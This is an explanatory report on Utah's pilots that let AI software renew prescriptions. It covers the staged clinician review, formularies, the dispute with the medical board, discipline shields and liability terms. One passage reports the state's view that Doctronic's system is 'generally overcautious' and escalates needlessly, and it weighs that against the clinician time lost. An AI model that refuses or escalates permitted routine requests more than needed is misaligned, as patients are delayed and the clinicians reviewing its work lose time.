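# Clinician Supervision of AI Prescription Renewal and AI Psychiatric Care

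## How AI renews prescriptions and how clinicians supervise it

In AI prescription renewal, an AI system decides whether a patient may have more of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. Utah was the first US state to allow it. The company Doctronic runs an online health assistant there that asks patients about their medicine, decides whether a renewal is appropriate and prepares the prescription for a pharmacy. A second company, Legion Health, has permission to do the same for psychiatric medicines only. Under the terms set for both companies, doctors check every decision at first and a small share later. Most of the dispute is about whether licensed clinicians can supervise such a system at that later stage without making care less safe, and how many of its decisions they need to see.

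The permission is a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state suspends enforcement of named rules for one company, for a limited time and under agreed safeguards. The Utah Legislature (2024) wrote these agreements into the state code as a way to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere". Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) negotiates each agreement, and the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), which licenses the state's doctors and pharmacists, also signs it. For Doctronic, the main rule suspended is the ban on practising without a licence. As long as the company keeps to the agreement, DOPL agrees not to enforce the ban against the software or the doctor whose name goes on the renewals, but patients keep their right to sue.

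### What a renewal decides

Official documents often call a renewal a "refill", but pharmacists also use that word for a further supply that the original prescription already allows. A renewal, as the term is used here, needs a new authorisation. It still requires less than a new prescription, for which a clinician has to diagnose the patient, choose a medicine and set a dose. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only a licensed physician may issue a new prescription, change the dose or change how often the patient takes the medicine.

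A renewal keeps the earlier choice of medicine and dose unless something has happened since that would make it a mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists such changes. A patient who takes an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or a patient whose medicine can harm a fetus may be pregnant. Kidney function may have declined in someone on metformin, a diabetes drug, or a hospital doctor may have stopped a medicine that still looks active in pharmacy data. If the AI renews in such a case, the result is an unsafe approval, meaning the system approved a renewal that should have been refused, changed or examined further.

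People do not always scrutinise renewals closely either. The same memorandum describes covering clinicians who work through queues of requests with little individual review. It also describes a Utah rule that lets pharmacists supply up to 30 days of a non-controlled medicine, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office concedes that the comparison is limited, because a local pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor examines the patient, while a text exchange with software offers neither familiarity nor an examination.

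Utah supervises AI more closely when it starts a treatment than when it renews one. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the state allowed the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. Two independent Utah physicians must approve each of those prescriptions before it goes to a pharmacy, while one is enough for a renewal.

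### Forms of supervision

Clinicians can supervise a renewal system in several ways, which differ in when they look and at how many decisions.

In pre-issuance review, a clinician checks the AI's decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. This is the only kind of routine review that can stop an unsafe approval from reaching the patient. In retrospective review, the clinician checks after the prescription has gone out, so a clinician who finds a mistake may have to contact a patient who already has 90 days of tablets at home.

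In sampling review, clinicians check a random fraction of decisions after they are made. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often the system errs, but it is unlikely to catch any particular error. If clinicians review 5% of renewals, on average 19 out of 20 unsafe approvals go unreviewed.

Escalation means handing a case from the AI to a clinician, and the AI, the patient or the pharmacist can trigger it. In an escalation-only system, clinicians would see only the cases that one of those three escalated. Utah has no phase with that name, but its final phase comes close for most patients, because once sampling begins, clinicians see cases outside the sample only through escalation.

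The first three forms produce an agreement rate, which is the share of AI decisions that the reviewing clinician accepts. Official documents also call it concordance.

### One request from start to finish

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. All three parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The contract includes the company's own proposal, which describes the workflow in detail.

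Suppose a patient needs more lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine. She opens Doctronic's web application and creates a free account. She must then acknowledge a notice that she is dealing with generative AI, that the company will use her data in certain ways and that she can complain to the state. Next, an outside firm verifies her identity to a federal standard for remote checks, partly to stop anyone from using several accounts to collect extra supplies.

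Next, she photographs her old prescription label or the pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the medicine, dose and prescribing details, and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If the software cannot match them, the request ends and she receives an apology and an email address for technical support. The workflow does not involve a doctor at this point.

If the match succeeds, the system checks Surescripts, a national network that supplies records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Surescripts shows what a patient collected and when, but not the laboratory results or visit notes that a doctor's own record would include.

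The longest step is an eight-part assessment, which is meant to follow the questions a physician would ask:

1. the exact medicine, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. new side effects or a changed response
5. interactions with her other medicines and supplements
6. recent changes in her health, including whether she has had the laboratory tests that the medicine calls for
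7. allergies
8. symptoms linked to the medicine or the condition

Much of this depends on the patient's own account. The system compares the result with clinical guidelines. If the renewal fits them, the system approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days and the prescription goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy. During the first phase, a physician reviews the prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. The system must escalate to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the medicine may be causing harm. The patient can also ask for a human reviewer at any point.

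The pharmacist sees a label showing that an AI produced the renewal, and can send the renewal to a Doctronic physician if they have a concern. The prescription also names a licensed clinician as the prescriber. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician approves each renewal directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the software. After the first phase, the named prescriber may therefore not have seen the prescription before it goes out.

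Patients can also renew each medicine only a certain number of times before they have to see a clinician in person or by video, but the agreement doesn't specify the number. Doctronic uses a language model to grade every conversation for errors, in addition to the clinicians' reviews.

### Doctronic's phases and formulary

The agreement divides clinician review into three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. They judge whether the decision was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate history, how well it screened for interactions and how sound its reasoning was. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision by the same criteria, but after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review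 of the whole system. The company must report how often physicians agree with the AI, separately for approvals and refusals, but the signed agreement sets no minimum rate.

Published accounts of these phases differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients, with no division by drug. The discrepancy comes from an amendment. In its answers to the public, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, and that each medication group now advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions. The office gives no date for the change. It must still approve each move to phase two.

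The amendment makes the first phase much longer. Under the old rule, 250 patients taking blood-pressure tablets or allergy sprays could have been enough to end pre-issuance review for every medicine on the list, including blood thinners. The office does not specify what the groups are, but if they are the nine classes in the signed list of medicines, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group leaves this phase.

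Sources also disagree about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases, and Dinsmore's account also goes straight from the first reviews to a 10% sample. The agreement provides for review of every decision in phase two and sampling in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from April 2026, similarly describes clinician review soon after each prescription. The office's published list of contract changes contains nothing about sampling in phase two. On the published terms, the 10% figure is a mistake, which matters because a 10% sample would leave about nine in ten phase-two cases without a physician's review.

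The formulary is the list of medicines that an AI system may renew. Doctronic's had 192 entries when the parties signed, including vitamins, heartburn tablets, non-insulin diabetes drugs, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. Later counts are slightly lower, at 191 in Fierce Healthcare and 190 on Doctronic's own page, *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. The state has since removed two entries, which explains the drop from 192 to 190: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythm, and a headache medicine containing the barbiturate butalbital. Controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring are excluded by design.

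Some of the remaining medicines may come with extra conditions. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that the system ask about bleeding, recent decline in neurological function and planned procedures before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Any positive answer would go to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal. The state's slides for its Medical Licensing Board, *Healthcare AI*, mention a clarified process for "certain drugs" without naming them, so it is unclear how much of the proposal took effect.

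### Legion Health's terms

Legion Health is a psychiatry clinic that combines clinicians with AI software. Its agreement follows the same sequence of reviews as Doctronic's but covers fewer medicines and fewer patients, and it has numerical pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which compared the two agreements, describes Legion's scope as non-controlled maintenance medicines such as SSRIs, a common family of antidepressants. The agreement excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year.

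| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | About 190, for many conditions | Psychiatric maintenance medicines only |
| Pre-issuance review | First 250 patients; since the amendment, 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests |
| Agreement rate needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98% |
| Retrospective review of every decision | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
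| Agreement rate needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 99% |
| Sampling review | 5–10% of renewals a month | Monthly random sample |

To pass, Legion's AI can have physicians disagree with it at most four times in the first 250 requests and at most nine times in the next 1,000. Nolla Health needs only 95% agreement for its acne prescriptions, but it must also show that its software never missed a hard stop, a condition that requires the software to halt and hand over the case.

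Legion's hard stops are suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a patient's request for a human. Doctronic's agreement has no such list for psychiatric patients, only general triggers such as clinical complexity and conflicting information. Yet its formulary, the broader of the two, includes a dozen medicines for depression or anxiety, among them the SSRIs sertraline and fluoxetine. A Utah patient on sertraline could therefore fall under either company's terms.

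### From signature to December 2026

Utah's Legislature created the AI policy office in 2024. Its director, Zach Boyd, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle signed the company's agreement on 23 October 2025, and the last signature followed a day later. Deseret News (2026) reported that the service went live in December. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. According to a status note on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the pilot was in phase one about three months after launch, and no serious safety incidents had been reported.

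News of a second agreement, with Legion, came in early April. The first open conflict followed on 20 April, when 11 of the 14 members of the Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months, in which reviewing physicians accepted 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The pilot was still in phase one that summer, seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare.

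The programme added three more pilots on 5 October, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). August AI joins Doctronic and Legion in renewals, Nolla Health covers acne care, and Expect Fitness covers physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that all three pilots start under human supervision but could eventually deliver care plans and medicines without human review.

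Legion had permission to renew prescriptions in April 2026 but had not renewed any under its agreement by 2 December. The April coverage could easily have led readers to think renewals had begun. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) described them in the present tense, as did the state's own page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, in its account of what patients experience. If Legion's 12 months run from signature, as Doctronic's do, about two thirds of them had passed by early December with no cases for a physician to review.

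Doctronic's status is less clear. Its 12-month term ended on 24 October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, which the company had to request at least 30 days before that date. In answers written after it approved the October pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still gave October 2026 as the end of the term and said it would have to decide whether to continue the pilot. Neither the agreement nor the answers record an extension, so the pilot's legal status in December 2026 remains uncertain. Its phase is also unclear. Doctronic advertises an AI with authority to renew prescriptions without a physician in the loop, but in the last dated account, from the summer, physicians were checking every case, and the office's answers mention no move to phase two. If the office did not extend the agreement, the state's promise not to enforce the licensing rules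 has lapsed, and the software has no authority to renew prescriptions in any phase.

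## The case for reducing clinician review in stages

Utah's AI policy office, Doctronic and Legion Health all defend gradually reducing clinician review as evidence of safety accumulates. They also point to patients who go without medicine because they cannot get a renewal in time.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the claim that missed renewals cause harm. When Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce blamed much preventable illness and avoidable spending on patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Even a patient who takes every tablet correctly can run out while waiting for an appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that new patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for one, and cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. An AI system could cut the wait for a renewal to minutes.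 In *Legion Health*, a profile on the website of their investor Y Combinator, Legion's founders describe stable psychiatric patients who wait days or weeks, pay for a visit and chase the pharmacy to stay on a medicine that already works.

Supporters also say that many renewals are routine. The department said renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, but gave no source. A patient who renews a medicine has already taken it. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) that the task was not necessarily risky, or even impressive.

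A narrow formulary and escalation then limit the remaining risk. Several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed Doctronic's list before launch, and the state says it removed further medicines that they considered too risky. Escalation is meant to catch unsuitable requests for the medicines that remain. A reporter for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) asked the system to renew a normally eligible prescription, although the reporter had recently collected the medicine and didn't need more. The system refused and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor. The State of Utah told its medical board that the system is generally overcautious and that this is good. Too much caution is safer than too little, but every unnecessary escalation takes up clinician time that the programme is supposed to save.

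Full review at the start protects patients and tests the system, because each disagreement between a physician and the AI gives the state a case to study. If physicians check a thousand decisions and find almost no errors, the next thousand checks will probably find few as well. Supporters argue that the physicians could then do more good elsewhere.

Saving clinicians' time therefore comes last. Zach Boyd of the state's AI office told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the state authorised the pilot partly to use the health workforce efficiently. Matt Pavelle of Doctronic hopes that within two years AI will handle more of the work that doesn't need a physician's judgement. But the company's reviewers start saving time only in phase three, when 1,000 renewals would require 50 to 100 reviews.

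It is less certain that clinicians would spend the time saved on harder cases. According to Legion's profile, the company wants to cut clinical labour costs and shift the industry's economics "from humans to tokens" (tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for). A clinic could use the savings to see sicker patients, or it could employ fewer clinicians.

### The estimate of 125,000 deaths

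The state's May memorandum links non-adherence to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It cites a 2014 article by Iuga and McGuire, but the figure is much older and its origin is unclear.

Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who founded a company to improve adherence, tried in 2009 to find the source of the number of deaths attributed to non-adherence for a presentation to investors. She describes the search in KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022). Papers cited other papers, and the last source was a volume of national death statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which did not mention deaths from non-adherence. The CDC compiles these statistics from death certificates, on which doctors cannot enter non-adherence as a cause. Firlik used the number anyway, partly because respected journals and competitors did.

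The number was circulating in Utah long before that. Stuart quoted it from the National Council on Patient Information and Education in *Noncompliance may cause death or injury*, an undated local newspaper article probably from the 1980s. The quotation gives no method, only the words "it is estimated". AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, still repeated the figure in May 2026, now as a count of preventable deaths. If the newspaper article is as old as it looks, the yearly figure has stayed the same for about four decades while the population and its medicines have changed, so it can't be a current measurement.

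Some estimates have a stated method, but they measure different things. *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States* (Thompson, Wang and colleagues, 2005) attributed 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease to poor adherence. Its model assumed that half of all patients adhere poorly, and the result was sensitive to that assumption. West Health (2020), a research group, projected 112,000 premature deaths a year among people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. That projection covers only patients who cannot afford their medicines, which faster renewal does not make cheaper.

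Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz blames non-adherence for over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical expenses. But in their 2005 model, Thompson and colleagues estimated that better adherence would avoid $52 billion in medical costs (in 2003 dollars) and add $156 billion in spending on medicines. Better adherence was still worthwhile in the model because of the value they placed on longer and healthier lives.

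The effect of a medicine is also hard to separate from the habits of people who take it reliably. *The Impact of Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Drug Therapy* (Gardezi, Aitken and Jilani, 2023) found about seven more cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 adults for every percent increase in non-adherence to blood-pressure medicines. This is an association across populations, so other differences between them could explain part of it. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* (Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of eight placebo-controlled trials in which patients who reliably took a placebo had 44% lower mortality than those who did not. The placebo cannot have caused this difference, so the reliable patients probably looked after themselves better in other ways.

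The same meta-analysis found that taking a medicine reliably can be dangerous when the medicine is harmful. Patients who reliably took drugs to suppress irregular heart rhythms had almost three times the odds of dying compared with those who did not. Flecainide, which Utah has removed from Doctronic's formulary, is one of these drugs.

Non-adherence harms patients, and Firlik suspects that the true death toll is above 125,000. But that number is too poorly supported to weigh against the risks of an AI system.

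### The share that faster renewal could prevent

Even a reliable death toll would overstate how many deaths Doctronic and Legion could prevent, because a late renewal is only one of many reasons people miss medicine. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that failure to get a renewal is "thought to account for about 30%" of the $100 billion cost. That would be around $30 billion a year, but the article gives no source for the 30% figure.

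The best available clue to how many patients faster authorisation would help is a survey of 24,017 patients who said they were still taking their medicine (Gadkari and McHorney, 2012, *Unintentional non-adherence to chronic prescription medications*). Over six months, 62% had forgotten to take it at some point, 37% had run out, and 18% had skipped doses to make it last longer. The 37% includes everyone who ran out because a clinic was slow, but also people who forgot to order more or could not pay. The share that faster authorisation would have helped must therefore be smaller, but the survey does not show by how much.

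*Adherence to Inflammatory Bowel Disease Medications in Southern New Zealand*, a small study, covered renewals more directly. Of its 164 patients, 20 gave reasons for failing to renew. Four had not noticed that they were running out, two did not want to renew, two mentioned side effects and two could not afford the prescription. Software that works only when the patient opens an application would have done little for most of these ten.

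Cost is a larger obstacle to taking medicine in the United States than in most rich countries. Scialli and colleagues cite a survey of people aged 55 and over in which almost 17% of Americans reported missing medicine because of cost, compared with less than 4% in Britain, France and three other European countries. They also cite an analysis of 195,930 electronic prescriptions in which patients filled only 72% of new prescriptions, and renewal cannot help patients who never start a medicine.

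The patients who stand to gain are those who want their medicine, can pay for it and lack only an authorisation. Nobody has established how many there are. The pilot could measure this by including questions for each patient about how many tablets they have left and how long their usual clinic would take to renew the prescription.

### Renewals that doctors already delegate

Doctors have long let others handle renewals, which gives supporters a precedent. At a rural family clinic in Hawaii, for example, pharmacists handle renewal requests, and *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* describes students doing the reviews.

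Trials of pharmacists are encouraging. *Repeat prescribing of medications*, which examines the risks of repeat prescriptions in primary care, summarises several. Zermansky and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned older patients to a pharmacist's review of their medicines or to their general practice's normal review, and found that the pharmacist could consult effectively. Bond and colleagues (2000) also reported results in favour of pharmacists. Problems with repeat prescriptions may become less common when a pharmacist reads both the clinical record and the medicines list and also interviews the patient. Doctronic's software interviews the patient, but it often has only a dispensing record to check the answers against.

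*Medication-Related Problems Identified Through Continuous Medication Monitoring* (Goedken, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports the problems pharmacists found when they checked every prescription at one independent American pharmacy. Over 12 months, they recorded 8,439 problems in 1,566 patients. More than 63% were non-adherence, which leaves at most about 3,100 problems of other kinds, or roughly two per patient. The study included only patients with at least one problem, so it cannot show how often an average renewal goes wrong, and a recorded problem did not necessarily injure the patient.

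These results only partly support the staged plan. They suggest that a careful reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor, but also that renewals that look routine often conceal issues worth finding. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, a Finnish study, likewise describes renewal as a chance for doctors to check whether long-term treatment is still appropriate.

The state's own precedent is weaker. Utah and most other states let pharmacists provide limited supplies of medication without the prescriber's approval. This shows that lawmakers accept some renewals on limited information, but the state's memorandum gives no figures on what happened to the patients.

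### Why the state kept the pilot running

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

The Utah Department of Commerce's main argument in reply was that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the plan now included many of the safeguards they suggested. The AI office receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot. The department also reminded board members that their role is advisory and invited them to help review the data.

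The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it does not justify the later phases, because it relies most on physician review, which the plan removes. The May memorandum has the same weakness. It recommends against requiring access to patients' medical records, partly because physicians still check every renewal.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it "does not yet have robust evidence on benefits". It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories, but had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once it knew more about safety. The office added in its memorandum that nobody can yet describe the safety and effectiveness of AI renewal with confidence, partly because the patients who choose to use it may differ from other patients.

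The office treats this uncertainty as a reason to continue, because a monitored pilot can provide the missing evidence. This is probably its best argument, since full review keeps the risk low while the state learns, and the state can stop at any point. The acne pilot follows the same approach, and Bruce describes it as having three stages of physician review. Stevens reported that outside evaluators were joining the programme. But the state would have to reduce review before it knew how much patients gain, and if they gain little, even a small added risk would be hard to justify.

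### What reduced review would have to catch

The plan works only if the early phases reveal the errors that could seriously hurt someone, and these are likely to be rare. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has only about a 22% chance of appearing among the first 250, and the physician would still have to recognise it.

Some harm may also develop too slowly to appear during an early phase. A patient's kidney function can decline over several renewals that each look much like the last. Logan, Conboy and colleagues (2026) note in *A better system*, a trial in Welsh general practices, that avoidable harm from poorly monitored repeat prescriptions has been known for decades and has proved difficult to prevent. Human clinicians wrote those prescriptions, so ordinary care is an imperfect standard for the AI, and a physician who agrees with a renewal may be overlooking the same slow decline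 as the software.

Later review must be able to show when the system gets worse, perhaps because of a software update or a change in the patients who use it. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and its unsafe approvals double from five to ten. Physicians who review a random 5% would see 50 renewals a month, and in most months they would find no unsafe approvals at either rate. Over a year they could expect to find three at the old rate and six at the new one, a difference that could arise by chance. Doctronic's original agreement lasted only 12 months, so with a sample that small the state would need other warnings, such as pharmacists' reports or hospital admission records, to notice the decline in time.

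## The case for a clinician's approval of every decision

Utah's medical board and the American College of Physicians want a physician to approve each renewal before the patient gets the medicine. They argue that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, and that someone with a licence should answer for the result. The contract between Utah and Doctronic weakens the argument about accountability, because it shields the named prescriber from discipline in the phases when nobody checks the prescription first.

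### What the medical organisations want

Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed the letter the Utah Medical Licensing Board sent on 20 April. They asked the state to suspend the pilot "pending further discussion" but did not list conditions for restarting it. They also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before launch and offered to help find safe uses of AI.

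*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot is a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce, which had consulted outside clinicians before launch, denied any financial motive. It also objected that state law requires the board to agree on such letters in a public meeting.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the call for suspension in May. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board on 25 June that it opposes autonomous renewal "unless and until" independent evidence shows that the practice is safe, effective and equitable. It wants evaluators to measure how often the AI agrees with clinicians, and also to look for missed problems, wrongful refusals and worse results among underserved patients. The college therefore wants a physician to approve every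 decision for now, but could accept less supervision if the evidence supports it.

The American Medical Association (AMA) took a related position at its annual meeting in June. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates told the association to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including AI that handles prescriptions, to work "at the direction of the treating physician". The AMA said its new policies treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

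This does not quite amount to approval of every decision, since a physician could direct the software through a written protocol, as Doctronic's physicians do. The words "treating physician" may be a bigger obstacle for Doctronic, because the doctor who chose the medicine usually works elsewhere and the named prescriber may never have met the patient.

The AMA has since ruled out medical licences for software (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). But Bruce (*AMA*, 2026) reported in October that the association's new framework would let AI earn clinical authority through evidence. The AMA therefore seems willing to let software do more clinical work, as long as physicians stay in charge.

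### Renewal as a chance to reassess the patient

Suppose a patient who takes amlodipine for high blood pressure mentions that her ankles have started to swell. Amlodipine often causes this, but swelling can also be a sign of heart failure. A doctor can change the medicine, order a test or arrange an examination. Doctronic's system can only approve the renewal, refuse it or escalate the case.

The American College of Physicians describes a renewal request as an opportunity to spot a worsening condition or a complication of treatment. The doctor may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses and whether the patient's goals have changed. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

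*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. If patients can renew from home in minutes, some will stop coming. A count of unsafe approvals would not reveal this harm, because a patient could miss years of preventive care even if every renewal was correct.

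These are good reasons for doctors to see patients regularly, but weaker reasons for them to approve each of the AI's decisions. In phase one, the physician reviewing a renewal normally reads what the software has collected without examining the patient, so the review does not replace the lost appointment. Utah addresses that separately by limiting how many times patients can renew before they must see a clinician. If the main concern is missed check-ups, that limit matters more than who approves each renewal.

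The board's claim that each renewal requires reassessment also goes beyond ordinary practice. Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited a 2024 article from the AMA itself, "Physicians can save 2 hours a day with annual prescription refills". A doctor who authorises a year's supply at once might reassess the patient only once a year. Doctronic's longest supply is 90 days, so a patient who used the service all year would answer questions about her health roughly every three months.

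Besides asking questions, someone has to notice when an answer doesn't fit, and a physician's approval could help with that. The college points out that physicians rejected some of the renewals the AI had approved, or asked for more information. In the state's figures for the first five months, they did one or the other for about 9% of the renewals the AI recommended. At that rate, physicians would hold back 22 or 23 of every 250. They were evidently not approving everything automatically, but the figure alone doesn't measure how many patients they protected from harm.

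### Discipline and the named prescriber

A patient can sue a doctor who signs an ordinary prescription, and the licensing authority can discipline the doctor, which can end a career. The authority can't discipline software this way because software has no licence. The American College of Physicians therefore wants clear lines of responsibility before the state considers reducing physician review. The threat of discipline could also prevent harm, because it gives doctors a strong reason to read each case properly.

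Schedule A of the agreement, the part that lists which rules the state will not enforce, removes much of that threat. It covers any clinician whom Doctronic employs or contracts. DOPL, the state's licensing division, agrees not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against that clinician if two conditions hold:

- The clinician relied on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber".
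- The clinician did not interact directly with the patient or another health care provider.

A physician who reads and approves a case in phase one does more than serve as the named prescriber, so the shield from discipline probably does not cover that decision. In phase three, physicians would review only a small sample of renewals, so most named prescribers would meet both conditions. Discipline would therefore largely end when routine review ends. Perrone reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

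The state's reason for this is understandable, since it would be unfair to punish doctors for decisions they never saw, and few would agree to take part on those terms. But it also means that no clinician's licence would be at risk for most phase-three renewals. DOPL can still act against misconduct that the agreement does not cover, and the state can demand changes from the company or cancel the pilot. Those powers put pressure on Doctronic, which controls the software, but they do not create the personal accountability that the medical organisations have in mind.

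The second condition also gives prescribers a reason not to contact patients. A named prescriber who phones a patient out of worry about a renewal loses the protection and comes under the ordinary rules again. A careful doctor may have little to fear from those rules, but saying nothing is legally safer. Utah could fix this by extending the protection to doctors who contact a patient in good faith over a safety concern.

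Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, a physician is the named prescriber "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", and each renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine by that physician". The company therefore tells patients that a doctor has practised medicine on them, but the state has agreed not to discipline that doctor for it. An earlier version of the terms described the renewals as issued under a physician's "supervision" and authority, but the company has since removed the word "supervision" from that sentence.

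### Lawsuits and the company's terms

Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against Doctronic. The company must also cover claims against the AI office and DOPL that arise from its work in the pilot, which shifts much of the state's financial risk to Doctronic.

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that three of Doctronic's terms could undermine those remedies, including a statement that the company could not be liable for malpractice and a very low limit on damages. The office reasoned that the company was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed removing the three terms for renewals, and the company has since changed them.

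| | Terms reviewed in May 2026 | Current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | No such waiver |
| Doctor–patient relationship | Denied | Exists between the patient and the named prescriber |
| Limit on damages | $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | The limits of the company's or its physician group's insurance |

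This is a large improvement for patients. Previously, a patient who had paid little or nothing could have recovered at most $200 for a serious injury, if a court had enforced the limit. By acknowledging a doctor–patient relationship, the company has also given up an obvious defence against a malpractice claim.

But the company replaced the old limit with a new one, and the Doctronic terms do not give the amount. The new limit applies to the company's "aggregate liability" for such claims, which could mean that all injured patients share one limit. A shared limit matters more for software than for a single doctor, because one software fault could affect hundreds of patients before anyone noticed. The terms state that some liability cannot legally be limited, so a court might not enforce the limit in every case.

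Patients must also take most disputes to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. They can opt out by writing to the company within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. Unless they also opt out of the class action waiver, they cannot sue together over a single fault that injured many people.

A patient could also have trouble proving that she had told the AI about a new symptom. The agreement exempts Doctronic's software from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, so she might depend on the company for the transcript. Doctronic does promise in its current terms to keep prescription-renewal records even if it deletes her account.

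### Malpractice insurance and unsettled law

Doctronic has told reporters that it has malpractice insurance for the AI itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company calls the policy unique, and Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) repeated its claim that the policy is the first of its kind. iatroX, a health software vendor, reports that Utah expects malpractice insurance to cover AI-related liability, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed that Doctronic's policy is the first.

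These descriptions do not show how much the policy would pay, which errors it excludes or whether it also covers the named prescriber. The payout limit is especially important because the company has tied its own liability to it. The state could settle these questions by publishing the policy's main terms and setting a minimum amount of cover.

Insurance can compensate a patient, and an insurer might demand better safeguards or charge more after a series of claims. But insurance pays only after someone has been hurt and has shown that the policy applies. An insurer's willingness to cover the risk at some price is not evidence that the system is safe.

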